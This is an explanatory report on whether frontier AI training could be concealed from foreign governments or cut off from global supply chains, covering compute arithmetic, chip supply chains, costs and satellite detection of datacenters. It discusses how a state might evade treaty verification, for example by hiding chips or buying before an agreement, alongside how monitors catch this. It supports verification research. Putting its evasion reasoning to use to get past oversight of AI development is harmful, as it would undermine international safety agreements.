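# Whether Large-Scale AI Training Could Be Hidden from Other Governments or Cut Off from the Wider Economy

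## What would it mean to hide or isolate a large AI training project?

To train a leading AI model, a developer runs many thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a small city. Because this much computing power, or compute, requires large buildings, large power supplies and chips from a handful of makers, many proposals for limiting dangerous AI development would have governments restrict or inspect large training projects. Whether such limits could hold depends on whether a state or company could carry out such a project without other governments finding out, and whether it could do so without relying on the wider economy.

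States may refuse to limit AI training unless they can check each other for cheating, because one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that nations are more likely to agree to rules they can reliably verify. In a precedent from nuclear arms control, negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. According to War on the Rocks, the treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, the only category that required intrusive verification.

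The question became more relevant to policy in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Two months later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a three-step slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because it argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That objection is somewhat weaker if nobody could build it without being detected.

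### Isolation and concealment

Isolating an AI training project and concealing it are different aims, though people often confuse them, and a project may achieve either without the other. An isolated project needs no outside suppliers, customers or investors, while a concealed project is one that other governments do not know about.

Huawei's AI datacenter at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is partly isolated but not hidden. It runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips instead of chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the datacenter's location and estimates its capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest AI datacenter, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Conversely, a military program that bought foreign chips through intermediaries and installed them in an unmarked building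 might stay secret for years but still need foreign suppliers for every replacement part.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* also separates hiding a project from isolating it. It estimates how much compute the United States could buy if it spent the same share of its economy on AI as it once spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. It leaves open how secret such a project would be and how far it would rely on private companies.

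The aims of hiding a project and isolating it can also conflict. Purchases leave invoices and customs records, so a secretive project has reason to avoid outside suppliers. But it would then have to make its own chips, and chip factories are larger and easier to detect than the datacenters they supply (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

Today's leading developers are far from isolated. Cloud companies own nearly all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

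### Grades of concealment

A project can be hidden to different degrees, depending on what other governments don't know. They may know about a datacenter but not its purpose, so its owner could report using it to answer customers' queries while training a forbidden model there. They may know that certain chips were made and sold, but not which building they are in. Or they may not know that the chips exist at all.

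| Grade | What other governments know | What they do not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret purpose | The building, and usually its chips | What the chips are computing |
| Secret building | That the chips exist | Where they are |
| Secret chips | Nothing about these chips | That there is anything to look for |

Most writers on verification distinguish misuse of a known site from the existence of an unknown one. Wasil and colleagues separate unauthorized training runs from unauthorized datacenters. Baker and colleagues want monitors to establish that the use of every known datacenter is accounted for and, separately, that nobody has secret datacenters or large scattered collections of chips.

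Hiding a building is also different from hiding the chips inside it, because monitors look for them in different ways. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a proposed deal between the United States and China, says that most chips sit in giant datacenters that are hard to hide, and that chip companies' customer records could lead inspectors to the rest. If a state hides a building from satellites but its chips appear in those records, monitors will find fewer chips than the records list and know roughly how many are missing. Chips that were never recorded leave no such gap, so they are the most useful to a cheater who can get them.

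Different parts of a project can also be hidden to different degrees. For example, a publicly known building might contain undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a check for this, in which inspectors calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare it with the site's actual use.

Hidden compute means AI chips that could be used to break an agreement and whose existence or location monitors do not know. It includes secret buildings and secret chips, but not a known cluster with a secret purpose. A covert project is any AI development that a state or company conceals from other governments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, for prohibited development that continues in secret while an agreement is in force.

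### Training runs, clusters and datacenters

The AI models at issue are very large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, computers feed the model a batch of data, typically text, and have it predict what comes next. They measure how wrong the prediction was and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this with new batches until the model has processed an enormous body of text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. All of this is arithmetic, and a run's size is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

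A large training run would take too long on a single chip, so developers divide the work among many. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and a set of chips networked closely enough to share one training run is called a cluster. The network itself requires substantial equipment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a reference design in which 8,192 chips need 256 switches in a lower layer and 36 more above them. Copper cables between racks reach about 3 meters and common optical links about 50 meters, so the standard layout is extremely dense.

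An AI datacenter is a building that houses one or more clusters. It supplies electricity to the chips, which turn nearly all of it into heat, and it carries that heat away. It also gives technicians access to parts that fail, which happens often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

"Large" has no fixed meaning in this field. Baker and colleagues take large-scale use to mean thousands of AI chips working for several months.

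### How big is a training run?

Four numbers give the size of a run:

**total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds**

Take 100,000 H100s. Each has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. Real runs fall well short of the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other, and because things break. At 40% of peak, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so:

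100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^26 FLOP

The 40% is an assumption, though the result is not very sensitive to it. At 30% the same run would take 39 days.

A developer can reach the same total with fewer chips by training for longer. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do it in ten months, while a single H100 would need about 8,000 years. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule forbids or monitors training, so whether it covers a given cluster depends on how high it is set and how long the cluster runs. Among the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey, the strictest limit is 10^24 FLOP, which the example cluster would pass in about seven hours. The loosest is 10^27 FLOP, which would take it more than nine months.

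A run of 10^26 FLOP is a fair stand-in for a leading model of late 2026. The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, some of which advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer backslashN (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning, and calls it really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to attract monitoring may soon be enough. Another user correctly replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. A run of 10^26 FLOP is therefore closer to a typical leading model than to the biggest one.

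A cluster of 100,000 H100s is also a small share of the world's supply. The standard unit for comparing clusters built from different chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million of them, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so the example cluster would have been less than 0.7% of the total. In the third quarter of 2026 the chip company Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents, enough for one such cluster every four to five days. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that the record size for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

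The H100 is now an old chip, and accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026. It is still a sensible yardstick because, by the Institute for Progress's count, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters at the end of 2025 mainly used chips of its generation.

### How much electricity does it need?

The example cluster draws roughly 130 to 150 MW. Published conversions range more widely than that, mainly because writers count different equipment.

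| Source | What the figure covers | Power for 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teague and colleagues | The AI chips alone | about 70 MW |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | A round figure of 10 MW per 10,000 chips | about 100 MW |
| Scher and Thiergart | Complete servers, from Nvidia's datasheet | about 130 MW |
| Teague and colleagues | Servers and network switches | about 150 MW |

Cooling adds to all of these, so a real site would use somewhat more power. Scher and Thiergart equate 6 MW, the load of 5,000 H100s, with what about 5,500 American homes use. At that rate, the whole cluster uses as much power as roughly 120,000 homes.

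A project with newer chips would need less electricity for the same work. The 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 needed more than 10 gigawatts in total, or around 0.7 kW each, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 kW for an actual H100 and its share of the server and network. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. The 130 to 150 MW figure therefore applies to only one generation of hardware, and anyone searching for a 10^26 FLOP project by its power use would have to lower it every year.

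### Who would want secrecy?

A state that has signed a treaty probably has the hardest time hiding a project. It has declared its datacenters, may have foreign inspectors on its soil, and must keep the secret for much longer than the month that the training run lasts. Lead times for essential infrastructure run to years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that urges the United States to build a secure national AI program. Wasil and colleagues say monitors should detect a violation before the violator gains any meaningful advantage, which gives them the construction period as well as the run itself to find it. However, a treaty party that keeps a lawful AI industry has cover for owning chips and employing engineers.

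A state outside the treaty does not have to make declarations or admit inspectors, and it may not want secrecy. It is more likely to struggle with supply, since the treaty's members could refuse to sell it chips, and isolation would then be harder to achieve than secrecy. States can also join or leave the treaty. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, raises the concern that a country could join, build up a chip industry while it is a member in good standing, and then withdraw. The country could do this without hiding any facility.

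A government that fears attack has good reason to hide its datacenters whether or not any treaty exists. *America's Superintelligence Project*, for example, recommends that the US program include offensive counterintelligence "that disrupts similar projects by adversaries". A government expecting such treatment mainly needs to hide where its datacenters are, and it could announce the project publicly as long as nobody could find the site. Teague and colleagues note that threats meant to deter a rival's AI project depend on being able to locate the rival's compute.

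Companies are in the weakest position to hide a large training project. A company acting alone has to deceive its own government as well as foreign ones, without a spy service or classified budget. Scher and Thiergart expect companies to be generally less capable than states at evading controls, more law-abiding, and more likely to have whistleblowers come forward. A company that rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, would also have to hide the project from the chips' owner. A company could do far more with its government's help, but it would then be running a state project under its own name.

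## Could a training project do without the wider economy?

No country can currently make a leading AI chip without imports. The machines that print the finest circuits come from the Netherlands, the company that makes most of the chips is Taiwanese, and two of the three suppliers of the chips' memory are South Korean.

How much a training project needs the wider economy depends on how long the project has to last. A state that wants to train one model only needs enough equipment on hand to finish the run, but a state that wants to keep pace with the leading developers has to buy or make better equipment every year.

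### Who supplies the chips?

Engineers lay out and test the design of an AI chip with specialized software. A factory then builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon, or wafer, using light to project each layer's pattern. This projection step is called lithography, and the most advanced factories do it with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows finer patterns. The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. In the last step, advanced packaging, a factory mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base.

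Koopmanschap and Barten point out that very few companies can do any of this. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates packaging, where no other company matches its scale or yield (the share of output that works). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make HBM.

Money alone would not replace these companies quickly. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, less than 1% of the light source's energy in an EUV machine reaches the wafer, so the machine needs enormous power and vacuum systems. CSIS also expects a Chinese replacement for the design software to start almost from scratch, because the existing tools contain models of the manufacturing process that took decades of industrial experience to build.

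Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, and that this will probably hold for some years. A secret project therefore has to get its chips from a factory that other governments know about, whether it buys them openly, diverts them or owns the factory.

### Power equipment, staff and data

The other inputs are easier to replace. Three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) make most of the world's large gas turbines, but a state may not need a new turbine. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 150 MW, and most industrial countries have single power stations several times that size. A government can also take electricity from other users, which a company usually can't. Many manufacturers, including Chinese ones, make transformers, which convert grid electricity to a voltage the site can use.

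Few engineers have managed the largest training runs, and most of them work for a handful of companies. But a state can recruit some and train others, and AI is reducing the number of engineers a state needs. Binder reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

Data is probably the easiest input to obtain without suppliers. A project can copy the public web once and store it. Reinforcement learning needs problems with answers that a computer can check, and existing models can help write them. However, a hidden project would lack the stream of conversations and corrections that a public AI service gets from its users.

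### How far has China come?

China is the best test of whether a state can replace foreign suppliers, because US export controls restrict its access to the best chips and the machines that make them. It has made the most progress with processors. Huawei and a smaller Chinese company, Cambricon, are set to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreats, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that some analysts expect domestic chips to take 90% of that market.

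CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. About 2.7 million of China's chips would be foreign chips that their makers modified for the Chinese market, and 1.9 million would be Huawei's. CSIS argues that these totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one place, and it judged that China could already match a 100,000-chip American cluster. The AI company DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at one site in Inner Mongolia (Hart, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, 2026).

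Chinese factories make these processors without EUV machines. In 2022 SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, made 7 nm-generation chips with older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. It split each fine pattern into several coarser ones and printed them one after another. The extra steps take time and give more chances for error, so a factory gets fewer working chips from the same machines. Huawei was reportedly testing its own EUV prototype, with volume manufacturing planned for 2027, but CSIS treats that as an allegation.

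Chip output is still a constraint. Li (2026), in *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips*, cites limits on Huawei's capacity and software as reasons Chinese AI developers are designing their own chips. These developers still need factories to make the chips, so they will compete with Huawei for the same production lines. Huawei has brought forward its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

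Memory is the weakest part of China's supply chain. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* divides high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into the memory chips, a base chip that routes signals to and from them, and the packaging that joins them, and finds a different bottleneck in each. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory for computers, roughly tripled its capacity in two years, to about 290,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. It planned to move about 60,000 wafers a month of that capacity to HBM3, an older generation of HBM, and to reach mass production by the end of 2026, according to Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026).

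That schedule has slipped before. CXMT originally aimed for the first half of 2026, but it had not placed orders for mass production when Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* appeared. Downing reports in *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026) that in late November 2026 no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume.

If CXMT did succeed, a single cluster would need little of its output. An H100 has five working stacks of eight memory chips each, so 100,000 H100s need 4 million memory chips. If a wafer yields 250 good chips, which is a rough assumption, the cluster would need 16,000 wafers, or about eight days of the planned production. Even at a tenth of that yield, it would need less than three months of production. China's HBM problem is therefore a serious limit on its AI industry as a whole, but a much weaker one on a single project with first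 claim on the country's HBM.

Huawei previously relied on a stockpile of Samsung memory from before the export controls, according to Wccftech. The stockpile let it keep making chips after it lost its supplier. Huawei now sells AI chips with its own HBM, but Downing notes that it has not named the source. Chips may therefore be hard to trace through their supply chain, since outside analysts can't say where a main component comes from even in a product on open sale.

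### Could a state pay for it?

One reported order priced 2,400 H100s, already installed in servers, at $120 million. That is $50,000 per chip:

**100,000 chips × $50,000 = $5 billion**

Doubling the figure to cover the building, the network between servers and the power supply is probably generous, and gives $10 billion. Electricity adds little. A 150 MW load uses about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost roughly $105 million at 8 cents each.

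Dozens of governments could raise $10 billion over a few years if they thought the project vital. China reportedly plans to invest $532 billion in computing over five years, or about $106 billion a year, so the cluster would take less than a tenth of one year's spending. Lack of access to chips rules out many more states than cost does.

It is harder to say whether a state could pay for the project without any revenue. A company that finishes a one-month training run can use the same chips to serve customers or rent them out. If the chips last five years, the run takes up one sixtieth of their working life, or about $83 million of the $5 billion. A secret project cannot easily sell the remaining computing time, so it pays for five years even if it needs only a month. It could use that time for more research or for running its models, but neither would bring in money from outside.

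Revenue matters much more to a state that wants to keep up. The largest AI sites have recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At constant prices, a state that started with a $5 billion cluster would need one costing about $16 billion a year later and $54 billion the year after that to keep pace. Computing gets cheaper over time, so the actual costs would be lower, but few states could pay them for long from taxes alone. The leading companies can sustain this spending because investors and customers help pay for it.

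### Would anyone notice the purchases?

Bank of America expects the world to spend $1 trillion on datacenters in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026). The $5 billion example cluster would be about 0.5% of that, though an order of that size would be large for any single supplier.

The power it needs would not stand out either. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 93 large "AI factories" with a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, as Morales reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). The average is about 540 megawatts, more than three times the power of the example cluster.

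Prices are a poor way to find a secret project. Contract prices for ordinary computer memory rose by about 60% in a single quarter of 2026, according to Borecraft, because of demand from the whole AI industry. An analyst could not tell from such a rise whether one more buyer had entered the market.

Delivery times are more useful, because the industry is short of so many parts. The IEA lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment among the limits on growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). When a factory has sold all its output, each new order delays another customer. The supplier has to decide whose order to fill first, so it has good reason to know who its large customers are. A state also has to order years ahead, which leaves a record in the suppliers' private books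 long before any training begins. Other governments could ask ASML, TSMC and the three HBM makers for these records, but if a state made its own chips, the records would stay inside that country.

A treaty to stop building large AI clusters would make secret purchases easier to spot, because it would remove most of the legitimate orders that now hide them. A $5 billion order is 0.5% of a $1 trillion market, but it would be 10% of a $50 billion one. A state planning to cheat would do better to buy before the agreement, when it is one of many customers.

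### Could a small project outgrow its suppliers?

Stockpiling only delays the need for suppliers. An AI project might end that need by improving itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world and can eventually make everything it needs. The economist Robin Hanson argued against this possibility in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), where "autarky" means economic self-sufficiency, and again in late 2008, when he debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* summarizes the exchange. "Foom" means a sudden, rapid rise in an AI's abilities.

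Hanson starts from the fact that specialization made the modern world rich. Specialists who work near each other improve faster than people who do everything themselves, and progress in one place depends on progress in many others. For example, each new generation of chips is harder to design, but a richer world can afford to spend more on designing it. Regions that were isolated in the past grew more slowly. On this view, a small group could overtake everyone else only if its progress depended on its own field alone and that field were powerful enough by itself to put the group ahead. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology. He did not rule out self-sufficiency, but he thought small groups that chose it would remain far less capable than small groups that trade.

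Yudkowsky accepted part of this. In *Total Nano Domination* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that someone who builds better software still needs Intel for hardware and a utility company for electricity, and can't improve either. He also guessed that a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not have let its owner take over the world, because the computing industry relies on chip factories. But he disagreed that this dependence would last. He argued that the more steps of production a group carries out itself, the more its improvements can build on each other. His main example was a hypothetical factory that builds goods atom by atom and can copy itself, which would have "swallowed" its own supply chain.

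The disagreement comes down to a number that Yudkowsky calls *k*, by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that each improvement a group makes leads to *k* further improvements. One initial improvement then leads to a total of:

**1 + k + k² + k³ + …**

If *k* is below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − *k*), so a *k* of 0.5 gives 2 and a *k* of 0.9 gives 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. Hanson's argument implies that a small group's own *k* stays low, because most of the improvements it needs come from elsewhere. Yudkowsky expected *k* to rise as a group did more for itself, but he did not think that using computers to design computers had been enough to push it above 1.

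Yudkowsky also stressed that self-sufficiency comes in degrees. A system might make 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one last expensive computer chip from outside. In the comments on the post, he argued that AI was more worrying than his imagined factories. One reason was that nobody yet knew how to get the most out of existing hardware, so an AI might improve a great deal through software alone.

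Events since then have supported each of them on different points. Hanson counted general-purpose AI among the dreams of autarky and wrongly doubted that anyone would build it soon. But the companies that built today's general models relied on one of the most interdependent industries in the world, as he would have predicted. Yudkowsky's feedback loop now exists in software, since AI writes most of the leading developers' code and does a growing share of their research. It barely exists in hardware, because these companies still buy or rent chips that only a few factories can make. Their position is close to Yudkowsky's case of the system that needs one last chip.

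Hanson's premise about specialists may also be weakening. Suppliers are hard to replace partly because they rely on practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI could put such knowledge into a form others can copy, and could let one organization process far more of it. A state with that ability could learn how to run a chip factory more quickly than China has, but it would still have to build the machines.

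Hanson's argument is less reassuring than it first looks, for two reasons. First, a hidden project can still read everyone else's published research while publishing none of its own, so it is only partly isolated. Second, Hanson expects groups that trade to stay ahead of isolated ones, but under a treaty that halted large training runs, the trading groups would have stopped theirs. A cheater could still overtake them, even working slowly and wastefully.

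### Could automation replace the suppliers?

Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has estimated how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. The estimate uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder treats the robots and computer chips that replace workers as more machines for the economy to build. Binder then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries together could grow by reinvesting their output. For output to double in a year, the existing machines have to replace what wears out and also build as much new capacity as there was at the start.

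By this calculation, the economy would double in about one year, or in under two years with construction delays. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips makes little difference, because they are a small share of total output. If half of all output went to people instead of new machines, the economy would double every 20 months. Growth would be slower starting from today's economy, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time. These estimates assume AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, and Binder says current systems are not close to that.

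Binder answers the objection that some tasks will resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This works for labor because people can change jobs, but it works less well for an isolated country that lacks EUV machines, since it has no spare ones to reassign. The tables also describe average American production, and their single category for semiconductors doesn't show that the best chips depend on one Dutch company. An isolated state would have to either recreate that company's work before it could grow at Binder's rate or accept worse chips.

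Automation could eventually give a large country a complete supply chain of its own, but the country could hardly build it in secret. Binder's scenario involves tens of millions of new robots within a few years and a doubling of the electricity supply. Other governments would notice that far more easily than a single datacenter.

### What can a project stockpile?

Chips are the most important thing to stockpile, and also the most practical, because a finished chip already contains the work of ASML, TSMC and the memory makers. If those companies stopped selling to a state, the chips it already owned would keep working.

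A training project would need some spare chips. If every interruption in Meta's Llama 3 run had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 17% a year. That is an overestimate, because software and network faults caused some of the interruptions. Even at that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose only about 1,400 in a one-month run. A state could buy that many spares with the original order for about $70 million more.

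| Input | To train one model | To keep up for years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips and their memory | Stockpile, with a few percent extra as spares | Recurs with each new generation of chips |
| Chip-making machines | Not needed | Recurs, along with parts and servicing |
| Power equipment | Existing power stations may be enough | Recurs as clusters grow |
| Skilled staff | Recruit once | Recurs, but less as AI does more of the work |
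| Data | Copy and store once | Recurs in part, as facts and tasks go out of date |
| Money | Roughly $5–10 billion | Recurs, and probably rises each year |

A stockpile of chips loses value mainly because others move ahead. If the record size for a single site kept growing at its recent pace, it would increase about 35-fold in three years, while a state that could no longer buy chips would have only its existing cluster, less any chips that had failed. A treaty that stopped everyone else's growth would also keep that state from falling behind, so a stockpile would be most valuable to a state that joined the treaty and then broke it.

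## What does a large datacenter reveal to outside observers?

A state that has stockpiled chips still has to house and power them. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 150 MW of electricity and gives off about as much heat, and its building usually takes more than a year to construct. Other governments can look for these signs with satellite imaging, which Wasil and colleagues list among the methods a nation can use on its own. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from datacenters that nobody was trying to hide.

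### Construction

Builders put up large datacenters in a fairly regular order, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of two large sites. They clear the land, lay foundations, raise a steel frame, add a roof and walls, and then install the cooling and power equipment. The process typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so a satellite has many chances to photograph it.

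One of the study's two sites is a 100 MW datacenter in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Fenced construction yards were visible there in May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. The visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an outside analyst could still tell that the project was behind its announced schedule.

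Construction is also the only time when satellites can photograph the inside of the building. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of equipment the hall will hold. Much less changes once a site is finished, so the study rates ordinary satellite photographs as better for tracking construction than operation.

Huawei's site at Horinger is close in size to the example cluster. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and that their servers and network use 170 MW. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch AI judged that the first building was running by June 2025 and two more by August 2026. It based these dates on satellite images, Huawei's statements and local government notices. The first visible sign of the site therefore appeared nearly three years before it reached its present size.

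### Power lines, substations and generators

Power lines run at high voltage because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. Delivering 150 MW takes about 630 amps in each of a line's three conductors at 138,000 volts, a common transmission voltage, but would take more than 200,000 amps at 400 volts. Engineers therefore bring the electricity in at high voltage and use large transformers in a substation near the building to lower the voltage.

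An American substation usually looks like a flat gray lot with metal frames and boxes. In China a building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out of it are still visible, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group maps AI datacenters. Most datacenters also have backup diesel generators, which appear from above as rows of identical boxes beside the main hall. A warehouse of the same size usually has loading bays and trucks instead.

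The size of a substation gives a rough idea of how much power it can supply. At xAI's Colossus datacenter in Memphis, the second site in the Federation of American Scientists study, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for a planned substation. The study inferred that another substation of about the same size could supply about 150 MW too, and the utility's later announcement was consistent with this.

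Counting generators can also reveal that an owner has broken a rule. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and 12 were visible in a satellite image that October. However, the photographers had chosen this site in advance and knew what to count.

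### Why is cooling so hard to keep indoors?

The owner has to move the chips' heat out of the building as fast as it builds up. Fans can blow it into the air. Gizmodo's *Data Centers Can Make Neighborhoods Up to 4 Degrees Hotter, Study Finds* describes exhaust plumes 8 to 14°C warmer than their surroundings. Warming a cubic meter of air by 10°C takes about 12,000 joules, so:

**150 million joules per second ÷ 12,000 joules per cubic meter ≈ 12,500 cubic meters of air per second**

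That is about five Olympic swimming pools of air every second, and moving it takes many fans with open sky above them. A cooling tower needs less air because it evaporates water, and evaporation absorbs about 2.4 million joules of heat per kilogram. If evaporation removed all the heat, the example cluster would use about 60 liters of water a second, or more than 5,000 tonnes a day.

Because the amount of cooling equipment depends on the heat, an analyst can work backward from it to the power use. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that this is why the group concentrates on cooling. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

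**power of servers and network = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a total capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in the building's permit implies almost exactly the same figure.

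Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, and the fans' operating speed could in principle double or halve the cooling capacity. The method can also produce large errors if an analyst mistakes one kind of equipment for another. Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft datacenter in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

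A more serious problem is that some large datacenters have no obvious external cooling. The standard Amazon building has no fans easily visible from above, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as designers pack more power into each building. For now it is an important exception, because the cooling is hard to see even though Amazon built these sites openly.

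An analyst can sometimes tell from a satellite image whether cooling equipment is running. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan blade leaves colored smears in the image. Epoch AI used these smears, water vapor above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside to judge when buildings at Horinger had begun operating.

### What can thermal satellites see?

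Thermal cameras can show activity directly because they measure the infrared light that warm surfaces give off, but low-resolution thermal images are a poor way to find a datacenter. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite measurements of ground temperature before and after thousands of datacenters opened, on a grid of 500-meter squares. It found that temperatures rose by an average of about 2°C at the sites and by 1°C as far as 4.5 km away.

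The blogger Masley objects that the temperature rise almost certainly comes from the buildings' surfaces rather than from waste heat. A sunlit roof or parking lot is hotter than the field it replaced, whatever is inside the building. A rough calculation supports the objection, at least for the wider area. A circle with a radius of 4.5 km covers about 64 square kilometers. Spread evenly over that area, the example cluster's 150 MW would add about 2.4 watts per square meter, roughly 1% of average sunlight. Most of the 11,000 sites in the study's database must also be far smaller than the example cluster. If Masley is right, a new warehouse would produce much the same warming.

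Measurements on the ground give better evidence of waste heat. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that air downwind of datacenters around Phoenix was up to 4°F (about 2°C) warmer than air upwind. The researchers already knew where the datacenters were, so these measurements don't show that waste heat could reveal a hidden one.

Sharper thermal images show individual machines. SatVu, a British company, has photographed a Texas bitcoin mine at a resolution of 3.5 meters. The company could tell which rooftop chillers and transformers were active, according to Pultarova's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu's first satellite failed in 2023. A second was working by spring 2026 and imaged a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude, according to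 SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026).

SatVu's thermal satellite images are more useful for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. Each image covers 16 square kilometers, according to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), so covering China once would take about 600,000 images. Thick cloud also blocks infrared light, although SatVu advertises its monitoring as working regardless of weather.

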